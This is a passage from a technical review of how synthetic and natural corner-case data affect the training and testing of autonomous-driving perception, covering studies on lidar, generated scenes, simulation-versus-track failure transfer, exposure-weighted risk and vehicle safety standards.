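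Jadon and colleagues give no score for the same detector trained only on Cityscapes. The closest comparison is with the four detectors fine-tuned on Cityscapes, which scored between 61.7% and 64.8%. For RealDriveSim, fine-tuning on these natural images raised the score by 16 points. On BDD100k, another natural dataset, fine-tuning raised it only from 20.1% to 21.1%. Without a score for a detector trained only on BDD100k, it is unclear whether the synthetic data were nearly as good as the natural data or the fine-tuning worked badly.

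The score before fine-tuning was also a poor predictor of the score afterwards. SHIFT initially scored almost 30 points lower than Synscapes on Cityscapes, but after fine-tuning it scored slightly higher, at 63.0% compared with 62.6%.

For lidar, Jadon and colleagues do report baselines trained only on natural data. The first two rows give mean intersection over union, and the last gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. All values are percentages.

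| Natural test set | Natural data only | RealDriveSim only | RealDriveSim, then natural data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 60.3 | 28.2 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| SemanticPOSS | 50.6 | 34.8 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| KITTI cars | 76.20 | 16.52 | Not reported | 76.76 |

Synthetic lidar data alone were a poor replacement for recordings, but combining the two gave better results than recordings alone. Some of this improvement may come from longer training, since the paper does not state whether all models trained for the same time. However, mixing KITTI with an older synthetic dataset, PreSIL, lowered the car score from 76.20% to 75.17%.

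The effect also varied widely between classes, which the average does not show. On SemanticKITTI, the mixture raised the score for trucks from 62.1% to 76.5% but lowered it for terrain from 78.0% to 70.8%. The natural-only model handled motorcyclists worst of all road users, scoring 0.0%, and the mixture raised this only to 1.0%.

### A gain in simulation and a loss on the road

Making synthetic training data more detailed can improve results in simulation but worsen them on natural recordings. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) found this in *Synth It Like KITTI* with lidar intensity, the strength of the reflected light. They generated about 15,000 lidar frames in CARLA, trained a car detector on roughly half of them, and tested it on the rest and on natural KITTI data. In one variant, software estimated each point's intensity from the angle of the surface and its brightness in the camera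 image, with some random variation.

The table shows average precision in percent for cars of moderate difficulty. A detector trained on the full natural training set scored 82.9%.

| Simulated training data | Tested on synthetic data | Tested on KITTI | Tested on KITTI after fine-tuning on about 400 natural frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sensor, CARLA's original boxes | 93.18 | 37.27 | 81.52 |
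| Simple sensor, smaller boxes | 89.53 | 62.77 | 81.39 |
| More accurate sensor layout, smaller boxes | 89.61 | 64.29 | 81.64 |
| More accurate sensor layout, smaller boxes, simulated intensity | 89.88 | 55.53 | 80.09 |

Including simulated intensity values raised the score by 0.27 points on synthetic data but lowered it by 8.76 points on natural data, so testing only in simulation would not have revealed the drop. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the network learned a pattern in the simulated values that does not carry over to real sensors.

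More detailed sensor physics did help in another case. CARLA's standard lidar stops at car windows, whereas a real laser beam often passes through them. Letting the simulated beams through raised the score on KITTI from 53.95% to 62.77%.

The labels had an even larger effect. CARLA's bounding boxes are bigger than the hand-drawn ones in KITTI, and shrinking them raised the score on natural data by 25.5 points. KITTI counts a car as found only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least 70%. If a predicted box surrounds the correct one but is 20% too long, 10% too wide and 10% too high, the overlap is 1/(1.2 × 1.1 × 1.1), or about 69%, and the car counts as missed. Part of the apparent gap between synthetic and natural sensor data may therefore be a difference in labelling.

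### How much a few natural frames add

After fine-tuning on about 400 natural frames, all eight variants that Marcus and colleagues tested scored between 80% and 82%, close to the natural-only score of 82.9%. Even the variant with oversized boxes caught up. The experiment did not include a detector trained on the 400 frames alone, so it does not show how much the synthetic data contributed, or whether good synthetic data reduces the number of labelled frames a developer needs.

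*Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) includes such a comparison, though for detectors of scratches on manufactured parts rather than for driving. Performance collapsed when the detectors were trained on less than half of the natural images alone, but stayed high with only 10% of them when synthetic images were added. With all the natural images, fine-tuning scored only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than mixing on a scale up to 1, so the choice between them mattered little.

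The advantage of synthetic pretraining seems to shrink as natural data become plentiful. When Marcus and colleagues fine-tuned on the full KITTI training set, the eight variants scored between 82.58% and 83.32%. Only two beat the detector trained on natural data alone, even though all eight had also trained on synthetic data.

### Replacing recordings or adding to them

A model usually loses accuracy when synthetic data replace real recordings and the total amount of data stays fixed. Tan, Kumar B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, tested this with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. The cameras stood at simulated and real intersections, not on vehicles. Every training set contained about 2,300 seconds of data, but the share of real data rose in steps from none to six sevenths. Mean average precision on a fixed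 test set rose with every step, from 4.26% to 15.69%.

Adding synthetic samples to all the recordings has given better results. Dream4Drive, a system by Zeng and colleagues, inserts 3D models of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects into recorded nuScenes videos. A generative model then renders the edited videos for all six cameras, including shadows and reflections. The researchers inserted ten types of object into seven recorded scenes, with six frames per video, which gave 420 samples, 1.5% as many as the natural ones. As a simpler alternative, they also projected the objects into the videos without the generative rendering. The table gives mean average precision in percent at the higher of two image resolutions.

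| Training length | Natural data only | With simple insertion | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Twice as long | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Three times as long | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The gain from Dream4Drive falls from 4.6 points at the usual training length to 1.4 points with longer training. Doubling the training time on natural data alone adds 6.1 points, more than the 420 synthetic samples add at the usual length. At the lower resolution, the gain from Dream4Drive with doubled training is only 0.3 points. Synthetic data therefore still help after Zeng and colleagues correct for training time, but much less than at the usual length.

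Realistic rendering also matters more with longer training. Simple insertion provides most of the gain at the usual training length but none at three times that length. This may be because a briefly trained detector benefits from almost any additional objects, while a well-trained one needs realistic examples.

Using 35 synthetic scenes instead of seven lowered the score at every training length, from 44.5% to 43.6% at the longest. Adding copies of the original 420 samples restyled as rain or night raised the score slightly, to 44.8%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that varied conditions and unusual layouts matter more than volume. Their results fit this for weather and lighting, but the decline with more scenes suggests a limit to how many unusual layouts are useful, at least on this test.

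An ordinary test set gives more weight to common situations, so results on it can understate the benefit of training data about rare ones. Objects inserted to the left of the car helped slightly more than objects inserted to the right, and Zeng and colleagues think this is because most vehicles in nuScenes are on the left.

At the longest training length, Dream4Drive raised the detector's scores on its two hardest classes, from 13.2% to 16.4% for construction vehicles and from 15.4% to 19.0% for trailers. The score for bicycles fell from 45.4% to 43.9%. The paper describes Dream4Drive as "significantly boosting corner case perception", but its tests use the ordinary nuScenes validation set. Trailers are a familiar class in nuScenes, and these results do not show whether the detector would recognise one lying on its side across the road.

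### Synthetic data for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model plans the car's path directly from sensor data, so researchers can measure the effect of synthetic data on driving as well as on object detection. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 60 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset in 3D, added simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and generated about 2,000 training samples. They measured the average distance, over three seconds, between the model's planned path and the path a human driver had taken.

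Adding 2,000 synthetic samples to 8,000 natural ones reduced the average error from 1.39 to 1.18 m, about 70% of the improvement from adding 20,000 more natural samples instead. With 28,000 natural samples, adding the synthetic ones reduced the error only from 1.09 to 1.04 m.

That comparison favors the synthetic data in two ways. Adding the synthetic data made the training set a quarter larger, so the model trained on it took a quarter more training steps if both models trained for the same number of epochs. The 60 rebuilt scenes were also missing from the natural training data, so the synthetic samples introduced new streets as well as new traffic. Adding the original recordings of those 60 scenes instead would have shown how much the simulation itself contributed.

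Ge and colleagues attribute the small gain in the larger setting to the test data, which mostly contain ordinary driving that 28,000 natural samples already cover well. This is plausible, but the test would give the same result if the benefit were just as small in rare situations.

Ge and colleagues also let two models drive in 30 rebuilt scenes that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 synthetic samples raised the route completion score of one model, VAD, from 42.01 to 53.03 and cut its vehicle collision rate by more than half. The other model, GenAD, improved its score from 44.87 to 49.65. Ge and colleagues suggest that models trained on recordings often learned to keep accelerating or keep braking, because about a third of the training samples show only one or the other. Simulated traffic that forces the car to change speed could correct this.

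But the same simulator produced both the additional training data and the test. The fine-tuned models could have adapted to its images and traffic, and they also trained for longer. A fairer comparison would include one model fine-tuned for the same time on natural data and another on ordinary simulated driving. Even then, only a test outside the simulator could show whether the improvement carries over to the road.

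### The A-Eye test rig

An older experiment tested training on corner cases more directly, although entirely in simulation. In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) connected two driving seats to one simulated car in CARLA. One person drove while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, which coloured each pixel by class. A second person saw the normal simulator image and could brake or steer when the situation became dangerous. If the network failed to mark a pedestrian, the first driver might keep going and the second would have to intervene. The system saved the three seconds before each intervention as a possible corner case.

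The researchers stopped training the network after only five epochs so that it would make more errors. The second driver then had to intervene about every 3.3 km. The researchers selected 50 cases involving pedestrians and used their 1,500 frames to replace the same number in a training set of 5,100. They then trained new networks from scratch for 200 epochs.

Since the corner cases contained many pedestrians, a network might improve just because it was trained on more pedestrians. Kowol and colleagues therefore made another training set with extra pedestrians in ordinary situations and roughly as many pedestrian pixels as the corner-case set. The scores below are intersection over union for pedestrians, averaged over five training runs.

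| Training data | 21 dangerous simulated scenes | 21 ordinary simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | 0.460 | 0.494 |
| With more pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 |
| With corner cases | 0.568 | 0.538 |

Training with corner cases raised the score in dangerous scenes by 0.108, but training with extra pedestrians alone raised it by 0.080. About three quarters of the improvement could therefore come from seeing more pedestrians. The remaining 0.028 is the best evidence that the dangerous situations themselves helped. In ordinary scenes, the network trained with corner cases did worse than the one trained with extra pedestrians.

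The paper reports a 2.19% gain from corner cases and no positive effect from extra pedestrians. Both claims fit the average over all classes in its results, but not the pedestrian scores.

The two drivers later repeated the test with the newly trained networks, without knowing which was which. They recorded 11 corner cases in 153 km with the network trained on corner cases, 13 in 121 km with the one trained on ordinary traffic, and 21 in 163 km with the one trained with extra pedestrians. The network trained on corner cases had the lowest rate, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain the differences.

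The ordinary traffic was simulated too, although Kowol and colleagues call it a "natural distribution". The experiment shows that synthetic corner cases can help with others from the same simulator. It also used a small, fast network from 2019, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

### The missing test on natural corner cases

None of the six traffic studies tests its models on a separate set of natural corner cases. Five report average performance on test sets of mostly ordinary traffic, and Ge and colleagues add a test in their own simulator. A-Eye is the only one that tests dangerous situations separately, but those situations are simulated.

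Average scores cannot fill this gap. As in the earlier example of a new class of road user, even a large improvement on a rare hazard would barely change the average, and a slight loss on ordinary scenes could outweigh that improvement.

The closest evidence comes from Irshad and colleagues, who trained a classifier on deliberately altered signs and achieved a modest gain on naturally damaged ones. But the classifier only had to identify a sign, not find hazards in a whole street scene.

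A direct test would not need a huge number of recordings. If one model misses the hazard in 40 of 100 natural scenes and another misses it in 25, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Developers could collect such scenes from datasets like WOD-E2E, keep them out of training, and train three models for the same number of steps: one on natural data only, one with ordinary synthetic scenes added, and one with synthetic corner cases added. If the model trained with synthetic corner cases missed fewer natural hazards than the one trained with ordinary synthetic scenes, the benefit would come from the corner cases and not just from more data.

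## Do failures on synthetic corner cases predict failures on the road?

A driving system that fails on a synthetic corner case has a fair chance of failing in the same situation on the road. Passing the synthetic test is weaker evidence that the system will cope on the road. The few experiments that have repeated simulated tests with physical vehicles or robots found that many simulated failures recurred, but that some physical failures had not appeared in simulation.

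A synthetic test can therefore be wrong in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) calls it false confidence when a simulator does not expose a failure that occurs in the real system, and a false alarm when it reports a failure that does not occur in reality. If a detector finds a simulated fallen tree because its outline is unnaturally sharp, but misses a real tree of the same size, the test gives false confidence and the car may hit the real tree. If the detector misses the simulated tree because of its odd bark but finds the real one, the test gives a false alarm and engineers may waste weeks on a fault that doesn't exist.

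Simulation and physical tests can agree at a high rate even when the simulator misses dangerous failures. If a car would fail 10 of 1,000 physical tests but passes all 1,000 in simulation, the two agree in 99% of tests, although the simulator has found none of the failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in reality.

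### Which parts of a test are real?

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding physical one. It can arise in any part of the test, and many tests combine real and simulated parts. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six components. The last column applies them to a test in which a physical car on a closed track has to brake for a pedestrian that software draws into its camera images.

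| Component | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and environmental conditions | Real |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Simulated |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they supply | Real images with a simulated pedestrian |
| Localization | The estimate of the car's own position | Real |
| Actuation | Steering, braking and the car's movement | Real |
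| ECU/control | The onboard computer and driving software | Real |

This test can show whether the car stops in time on a wet road once it has detected the pedestrian. If the car fails to detect her, the cause may be the way the software drew her. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports a similar view from practitioners at several companies, who said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

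Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. About 76% try to reduce it. The studies' measurements fall into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two families, and only three cover all four. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it misses companies' unpublished tests.

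Even a study that covers all four families may not show which differences change a test's result. More realistic asphalt may have no effect on the car's behaviour, while a delay of 0.1 seconds lets a car at 50 km/h travel another 1.4 m, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. To find out, researchers would have to vary the differences one at a time and record both the car's behaviour and the result.

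### Pasted and physical obstacles

The fairest comparison of pasted and physical obstacles would put the same object in the same place, once with software and once by hand. Public test sets only approximate this. Fishyscapes, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects, has one test set with objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs and another with physical obstacles from Lost and Found. The streets, objects and distances also differ between the two sets, so a gap in a detector's scores does not isolate the effect of pasting.

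Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems with the same track layouts and obstacle positions in four ways:

- entirely in simulation
- with the physical car moving but receiving only simulated sensor data
- with the physical car receiving real sensor data into which software had inserted virtual obstacles
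- with the physical car and physical obstacles

Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second, so the software could draw each virtual obstacle from the correct angle. The software also added the obstacle to the depth sensor's data, keeping the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so that the depth data matched the car's camera images.

Of the three partly or fully simulated methods, only the one with inserted obstacles reproduced the failures from the physical tests. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. This is good evidence for pasting obstacles into real sensor data instead of rendering the whole scene. However, the obstacles stood still under indoor light, and the depth sensor reached only 5 m. A flooded road would be much harder to insert, because the water would have to reflect its surroundings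 and change how the car moves.

### Computed and natural bad weather

Schmidt and colleagues also tested their fog detector on rain and natural bad weather. Its AUROC was 84.5% for computed fog overall, 99.1% for computed rain, and 99.9% for ACDC, a set of natural recordings made in fog, rain, snow and at night.

A different camera and different streets may be enough to explain the result for ACDC, because the detector also reached 99.9% on A2D2, the German dataset, which Schmidt and colleagues did not include for its weather. These figures therefore don't establish that natural bad weather is more unusual for a model than synthetic bad weather. Testing that would require clear and foggy photographs of the same street from the same camera, plus synthetic fog of the same density added to the clear ones.

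Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, used both a simulator and a physical vehicle in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and partly hid the sign behind objects such as a parked ambulance. A test counted as safe if the average confidence of five detectors reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

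Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. In one clear-weather test, the ambulance delayed detection until the car was about 13.5 m from the sign. With a one-second reaction time, the car would travel 13.4 m before braking, so it would only begin to slow down as it reached the sign.

Vassilev and colleagues ran far fewer tests with the physical vehicle. They report that perception got worse in these too, as the simulation had led them to expect, but they describe this check as qualitative. It supports the finding that perception gets worse, but not the figure of 13.5 m. A detector that recognised the real sign at 30 m and one that recognised it at 10 m could both count as "worse than in clear conditions", although only the first would let the car stop in time.

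### Fog over a staged obstacle

The fogged version of Lost and Found combines a semantic corner case (the obstacle) with a covariate one (the fog). Schmidt and colleagues used it to test U3HS and P2F, the segmentation models from their Cityscapes experiment. Both models also score how unfamiliar each pixel is. A separate detector scored each image as a whole.

In the table, average precision measures how well a model separates obstacle pixels from ordinary ones. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels the model flags as obstacles when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. All values except the fog density are percentages.

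| Fog density parameter | U3HS average precision | U3HS false positives | P2F average precision | P2F false positives | Separation of foggy from clear images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | n/a |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 70.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 88.2 |

The lightest fog raised the U3HS false-positive rate the most, from 26.1% to 45.4%, and the whole-image detector was worst at detecting it. A car that relied on that detector would therefore get the least warning when U3HS produced the most false positives. Schmidt and colleagues had found that light fog on Cityscapes was hard to detect but did little harm to segmentation. It did harm obstacle detection with U3HS.

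P2F, by contrast, became slightly better at finding obstacles as the fog thickened, possibly because the synthetic fog hides distant clutter more than nearby obstacles. At the highest density, an obstacle 20 m away keeps 67% of its light and a building 100 m away only 14%. Natural fog might not have this effect, because it can also scatter the light from headlights and leave moisture on the lens. P2F may therefore be less robust in natural fog than it appears. Researchers could check by photographing the same staged obstacle on a clear morning and a foggy one.

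### Replaying simulated failures with a physical car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. Software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she paused. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. Of the 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe.

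The researchers chose seven of these tests and repeated them on the track, using a Lincoln MKZ with the Apollo 3.5 driving software and a dummy on a motorised platform. They ran each test two to five times.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Marginally safe (3 tests) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

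In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If the simulated and physical results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven between the unsafe test cases and the rest would occur less than 1% of the time. However, eight runs, even if they were independent, would be compatible with a recurrence rate anywhere from about 25% to just over 90%.

Two of the three safe runs of the "unsafe" tests came from a test that was unsafe in two other physical runs. The simulator had therefore found a real failure that occurs only some of the time, and a tester who drove the test only once might have dismissed it as a false alarm. The results of a marginally safe test varied even more, with the closest distance ranging from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. In one clear case of false confidence, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but once came within 1.94 m on the track.

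Fremont and colleagues also replayed the recorded data to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the car alternated between yielding and driving on, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They attributed only the run that ended in the collision to perception, because the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that planning failures carry over from simulation, and much weaker evidence about failures to detect an object.

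Some of the variation came from the driving software, which could behave differently when the same simulated test was repeated. To measure this, the researchers simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings from the track. Averaged over the whole drive, the simulated paths differed from the physical path roughly three to six times as much as they differed from one another, so randomness in the software cannot explain the whole gap. The researchers suspect that the way the simulator handled a slight uphill slope made the car turn too sharply.

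*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) repeated simulated disturbances on a physical mobile robot and also found that simulation can give false confidence. The simulator had predicted 67% of the disturbances that made the robot leave its permitted area. The other 28 had appeared harmless in simulation. The study suggests sensor noise, friction and lighting as possible causes and warns against treating a simulated pass as proof of safety. The share of missed failures may differ for a car.

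Physical tests can also reveal which part of a simulator is wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated stunt car with a physical one. The simulated car recorded sharp sideways jolts while its body barely rolled, which suggests that its suspension was too stiff. The fault became apparent only when the two sets of measurements were compared. A similar fault could distort a test in which a car swerves around a fallen tree, even if its cameras detect the tree perfectly.

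### When simulators disagree

Physical tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. Running a test in several simulators is faster, but the same driver-assistance system can produce different results in each. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators. It classifies a failure as valid if it occurs in all three and invalid if it occurs in only some, on the assumption that a failure in all three comes from a true defect in the driving system.

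This assumption is less reliable if the simulators make the same errors. Suppose each of the three wrongly reports a failure in 10% of the tests that a physical car would pass. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.1% of these tests. But if they use the same crude pedestrian model and the detector fails because of it, all three could be wrong in up to 10%.

Requiring simulators to agree also discards genuine failures. If each of three simulators independently reproduces 67% of them, as in the robot experiment, all three will reproduce only about 30%. Agreement is therefore a sensible way to decide which failures to investigate first, but a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their mapping that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical results.

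### Ranking models, finding failures and estimating rates

Synthetic corner cases can be good enough to rank models, because an error in the images that lowers every score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. The 13 models that Tang and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order on natural and synthetic corner cases. The order is less reliable if developers trained the models in the simulator they use for the test. In the lidar experiments by Marcus and colleagues, the training data that gave the highest score in simulation gave the lowest score on natural recordings.

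Simulation is most useful for finding candidate failures. If 2% of tests are unsafe, a team that chooses 25 at random for the track will find an average of 0.5 failures. Fremont and colleagues chose tests that had failed in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were unsafe. Some false alarms are acceptable here, since the track test will usually expose them.

Estimating how often a car will fail is much harder, because the answer depends on the failures that the simulator misses. Suppose the shares from the track applied to all 1,294 simulated tests. The physical failure rate would then be

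$$0.02 \times 0.625 + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 1.3\% + 6.5\% = 7.8\%$$

Most of these failures would come from tests that the car had passed in simulation. The figure is probably too high, since two thirds of the "safe" runs on the track came from tests chosen for being close to failure. If every test passed in simulation would also be passed on the track, the rate would be 1.3%. The simulator alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Software also picked the pedestrians' timings at random, so neither figure would describe the failure rate with pedestrians on public roads.

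Paired tests can correct such an estimate. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. In a simple version, a tester runs a small number of scenarios both physically and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation only:

$$\text{estimate} = r_{\text{small}} - (s_{\text{small}} - s_{\text{large}})$$

Here r is the physical failure rate and s the simulated one. If the car fails 10% of the small set in simulation but only 8% of the large set, the small set was harder than average. If it also fails 6% of the small set in physical tests, the corrected estimate is 6% − (10% − 8%) = 4%. This is more precise than the physical tests alone only if the physical and simulated results are closely related. The small set must also be a random sample of the large one, and the large one must reflect how often each situation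 occurs on the road. A developer can run matching physical and simulated tests for hesitating pedestrians, but can hardly do so for floods deep enough to sweep a car away.

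## Does the origin of a corner case matter for safety?

Origin would not matter for safety if developers already knew how often a car meets each kind of corner case, how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure does. The expected harm over a distance d would then be

$$H = d\,(r_1 f_1 s_1 + r_2 f_2 s_2 + \dots)$$

with one term for each kind of case. Here r is the exposure, meaning the number of encounters per kilometre, f is the probability that the car fails in an encounter, and s is the average harm per failure. None of these values records where a case came from. If a car doesn't brake for a tree lying across the road, the crash is the same whether a storm or a film crew put the tree there.

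This argument against origin is correct as far as it goes. In practice, however, developers have to estimate all three values and then decide what to change. Origin could still matter to them in three ways:

- It may determine whether they can estimate exposure from past driving.
- It may determine whether a failure rate measured in a test also holds on the road.
- It may determine which remedy works.

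### Why exposure changes the ranking

Exposure is easy to leave out because a test set can be used without it. For instance, the weighted loss of Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick has no term for how often a kind of sample occurs. The following example compares two types of corner case, A and B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Once per 10 million km | Once per 10,000 km |
| Probability of failure | 10% | 1% |
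| Encounters in 10 million km | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures in 10 million km | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected failures in 500 synthetic tests of each type | 50 | 5 |

Type A looks ten times as bad as type B in the synthetic tests, but type B causes 100 times as many failures on the road. Eliminating every type A failure would prevent 0.1 failures per 10 million km, as would lowering the type B failure rate from 1% to 0.99%.

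The overall test score depends on the mix of tests that the developer happened to generate. With 500 tests of each type, the car fails 5.5% of them. With 900 of type A and 100 of type B, the same car fails 9.1%. On the road, nearly all of the car's encounters with these two types are type B, so it fails in about 1% of them. More synthetic tests would give more precise estimates of the 10% failure rate for type A and the 1% rate for type B, but they wouldn't measure how often the car encounters each type on the road.

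Severity can reverse the ranking again. If a type A failure is a car driving into deep floodwater and a type B failure is usually a scraped bumper, the average type A failure could easily be more than 100 times as harmful. Type A would then deserve more attention despite its rarity.

### Can past driving reveal the exposure?

The rate of random events can often be estimated from driving data. If a fleet meets ten fallen trees in 50 million km, the estimated rate is one per 5 million km. Assuming the encounters are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 2.7 million km to one per 10.4 million km. A developer whose fleet has driven 300 million km without meeting a lion can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million km, at least on similar roads. The uncertainty is greater for floods and other events that cluster.

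The same calculation fails for an attack. A fleet may drive 300 million km without meeting a manipulated sign, then pass one 200 times in a day because someone has put it up on a busy route. If the sign misleads the cars 10% of the time, they fail 20 times that day. The earlier count was accurate, but it didn't limit what an attacker might do next.

An attacker also influences the probability of failure. Suppose a model misreads one in 10,000 random patterns. An attacker who can try 50,000 patterns on a copy of the model will find about five that work and use one of them. The average failure rate over random patterns is then almost irrelevant. Cars with the same software may share the same weakness, so one such pattern could affect the whole fleet.

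Not all deliberate changes behave like this, since fleet data can be used to estimate how often joke stickers appear, just as it can for fallen trees. Origin therefore affects whether past driving data can be used to estimate exposure, but the important distinction is whether someone is choosing cases because the model fails on them. The division into natural and artificial cases only roughly matches this distinction.

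### Does the evidence carry over to the road?

For safety, the origin of the data matters more than the origin of the situation. If researchers place a tyre on a road and photograph it, the image shows how a real tyre looks. A rendered tyre may not look like a real one, so a passed test may give false confidence.

Natural data leave other doubts, however. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that including real-world content does not by itself establish that a driving system will behave the same way on the road. They also distinguish processing recordings from running a new physical test, and note that tests on fixed recordings can identify different inputs as causes of failure than tests in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Even a physical test with a small-scale car does not establish that the result holds for a full-size one.

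Developers could avoid many of these doubts by testing only on the road, but this would take too long. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Software changes can then require new evidence.

Exposure helps developers decide which synthetic results to check first. If the true failure rate for type B is 2% instead of 1%, the fleet will have ten more failures in 10 million km, 100 times the total for type A. Type B is also much easier to check, because the fleet meets it 1,000 times over that distance and developers can compare those natural recordings with the synthetic tests. They may have only one recording of type A, or none. Developers therefore have the least evidence about whether synthetic results transfer to the road for the cases they most need to synthesise.

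### Which remedy fits?

Knowing why a model failed is often more useful for fixing it than knowing whether the corner case was natural or artificial. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) sorts corner cases by their causes within the neural network, and relates the network's performance to how many data points were available during development and validation. For example, if a model misses overturned lorries and its training data contained none, adding some may help. If the data contained thousands, the problem probably lies in the labels, the sensors or the design of the network. This is true whether the lorries crashed or researchers laid them on their sides.

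The origin of a corner case becomes important after the developer has repaired the model, because an attacker, unlike a storm, may look for another way to confuse it. For example, the sign classifier that Irshad and colleagues trained on altered images remained vulnerable to new attacks. Developers therefore also need defences outside the model, such as comparing signs with a map, controlling who can change the training data, and warning the fleet when one car detects a manipulated sign.

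When change is gradual, a single round of training will eventually become outdated, so developers also have to monitor and update the model. If a failure occurs only in simulation, the developer should repair the simulator rather than change the driving software. Retraining the model on a badly drawn tree might remove the failure from the test report without making the car any safer.

### Four origins, four kinds of exposure

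The table summarises how exposure and the effect of a repair differ between the four origins.

| Origin | Exposure | How to estimate it | What may happen after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random event | Roughly stable over the years, but often clustered | Count encounters per kilometre | The event keeps occurring at about the same rate |
| Gradual change | Rises, falls or follows the seasons | Count repeatedly and watch the trend | New variants appear |
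| Manipulation | Chosen by an opponent | Judge who could carry out the attack, at what cost and where | The opponent looks for another weakness |
| Synthesis | None until the developer assigns one | Use the exposure of a natural counterpart, if there is one | The failure may return with a new version of the simulator |

The ranking can change within a few years if cars start to encounter a corner case more or less often. For example, a new type of delivery vehicle might at first be as rare as type A and handled equally badly, causing 0.1 failures per 10 million km. If encounters double every year and nobody updates the model, the vehicle will cause 6.4 failures over the same distance after six years and 12.8 after seven, more than type B. A developer who measured exposure only in the first year would have ranked it near the bottom.

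Synthetic cases need weights based on real-world frequency data from outside the dataset. If fallen trees occur once per 5 million km, 1,000 synthetic images of them together represent that rate. Generating another 9,000 reduces each image's weight to a tenth and leaves the exposure to fallen trees unchanged.

The mix within each type needs weighting too. Suppose half the synthetic trees appear at night, compared with a fifth of natural ones, and the car fails in 20% of night tests and 5% of daytime tests. The unweighted failure rate is 12.5%, but the rate that matches natural conditions is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. For a lion on a motorway, there may be only an upper limit on how often it occurs naturally. A test can still reveal a weakness in that case, but the results can't be used to estimate how many crashes it will cause.

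### How standards divide the ground

International standards treat hazards and attacks in separate documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers unreasonable risk caused by a gap in the specification or by the limited performance of an electrical or electronic component, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a bear. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed circuit.

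ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, from concept to decommissioning.

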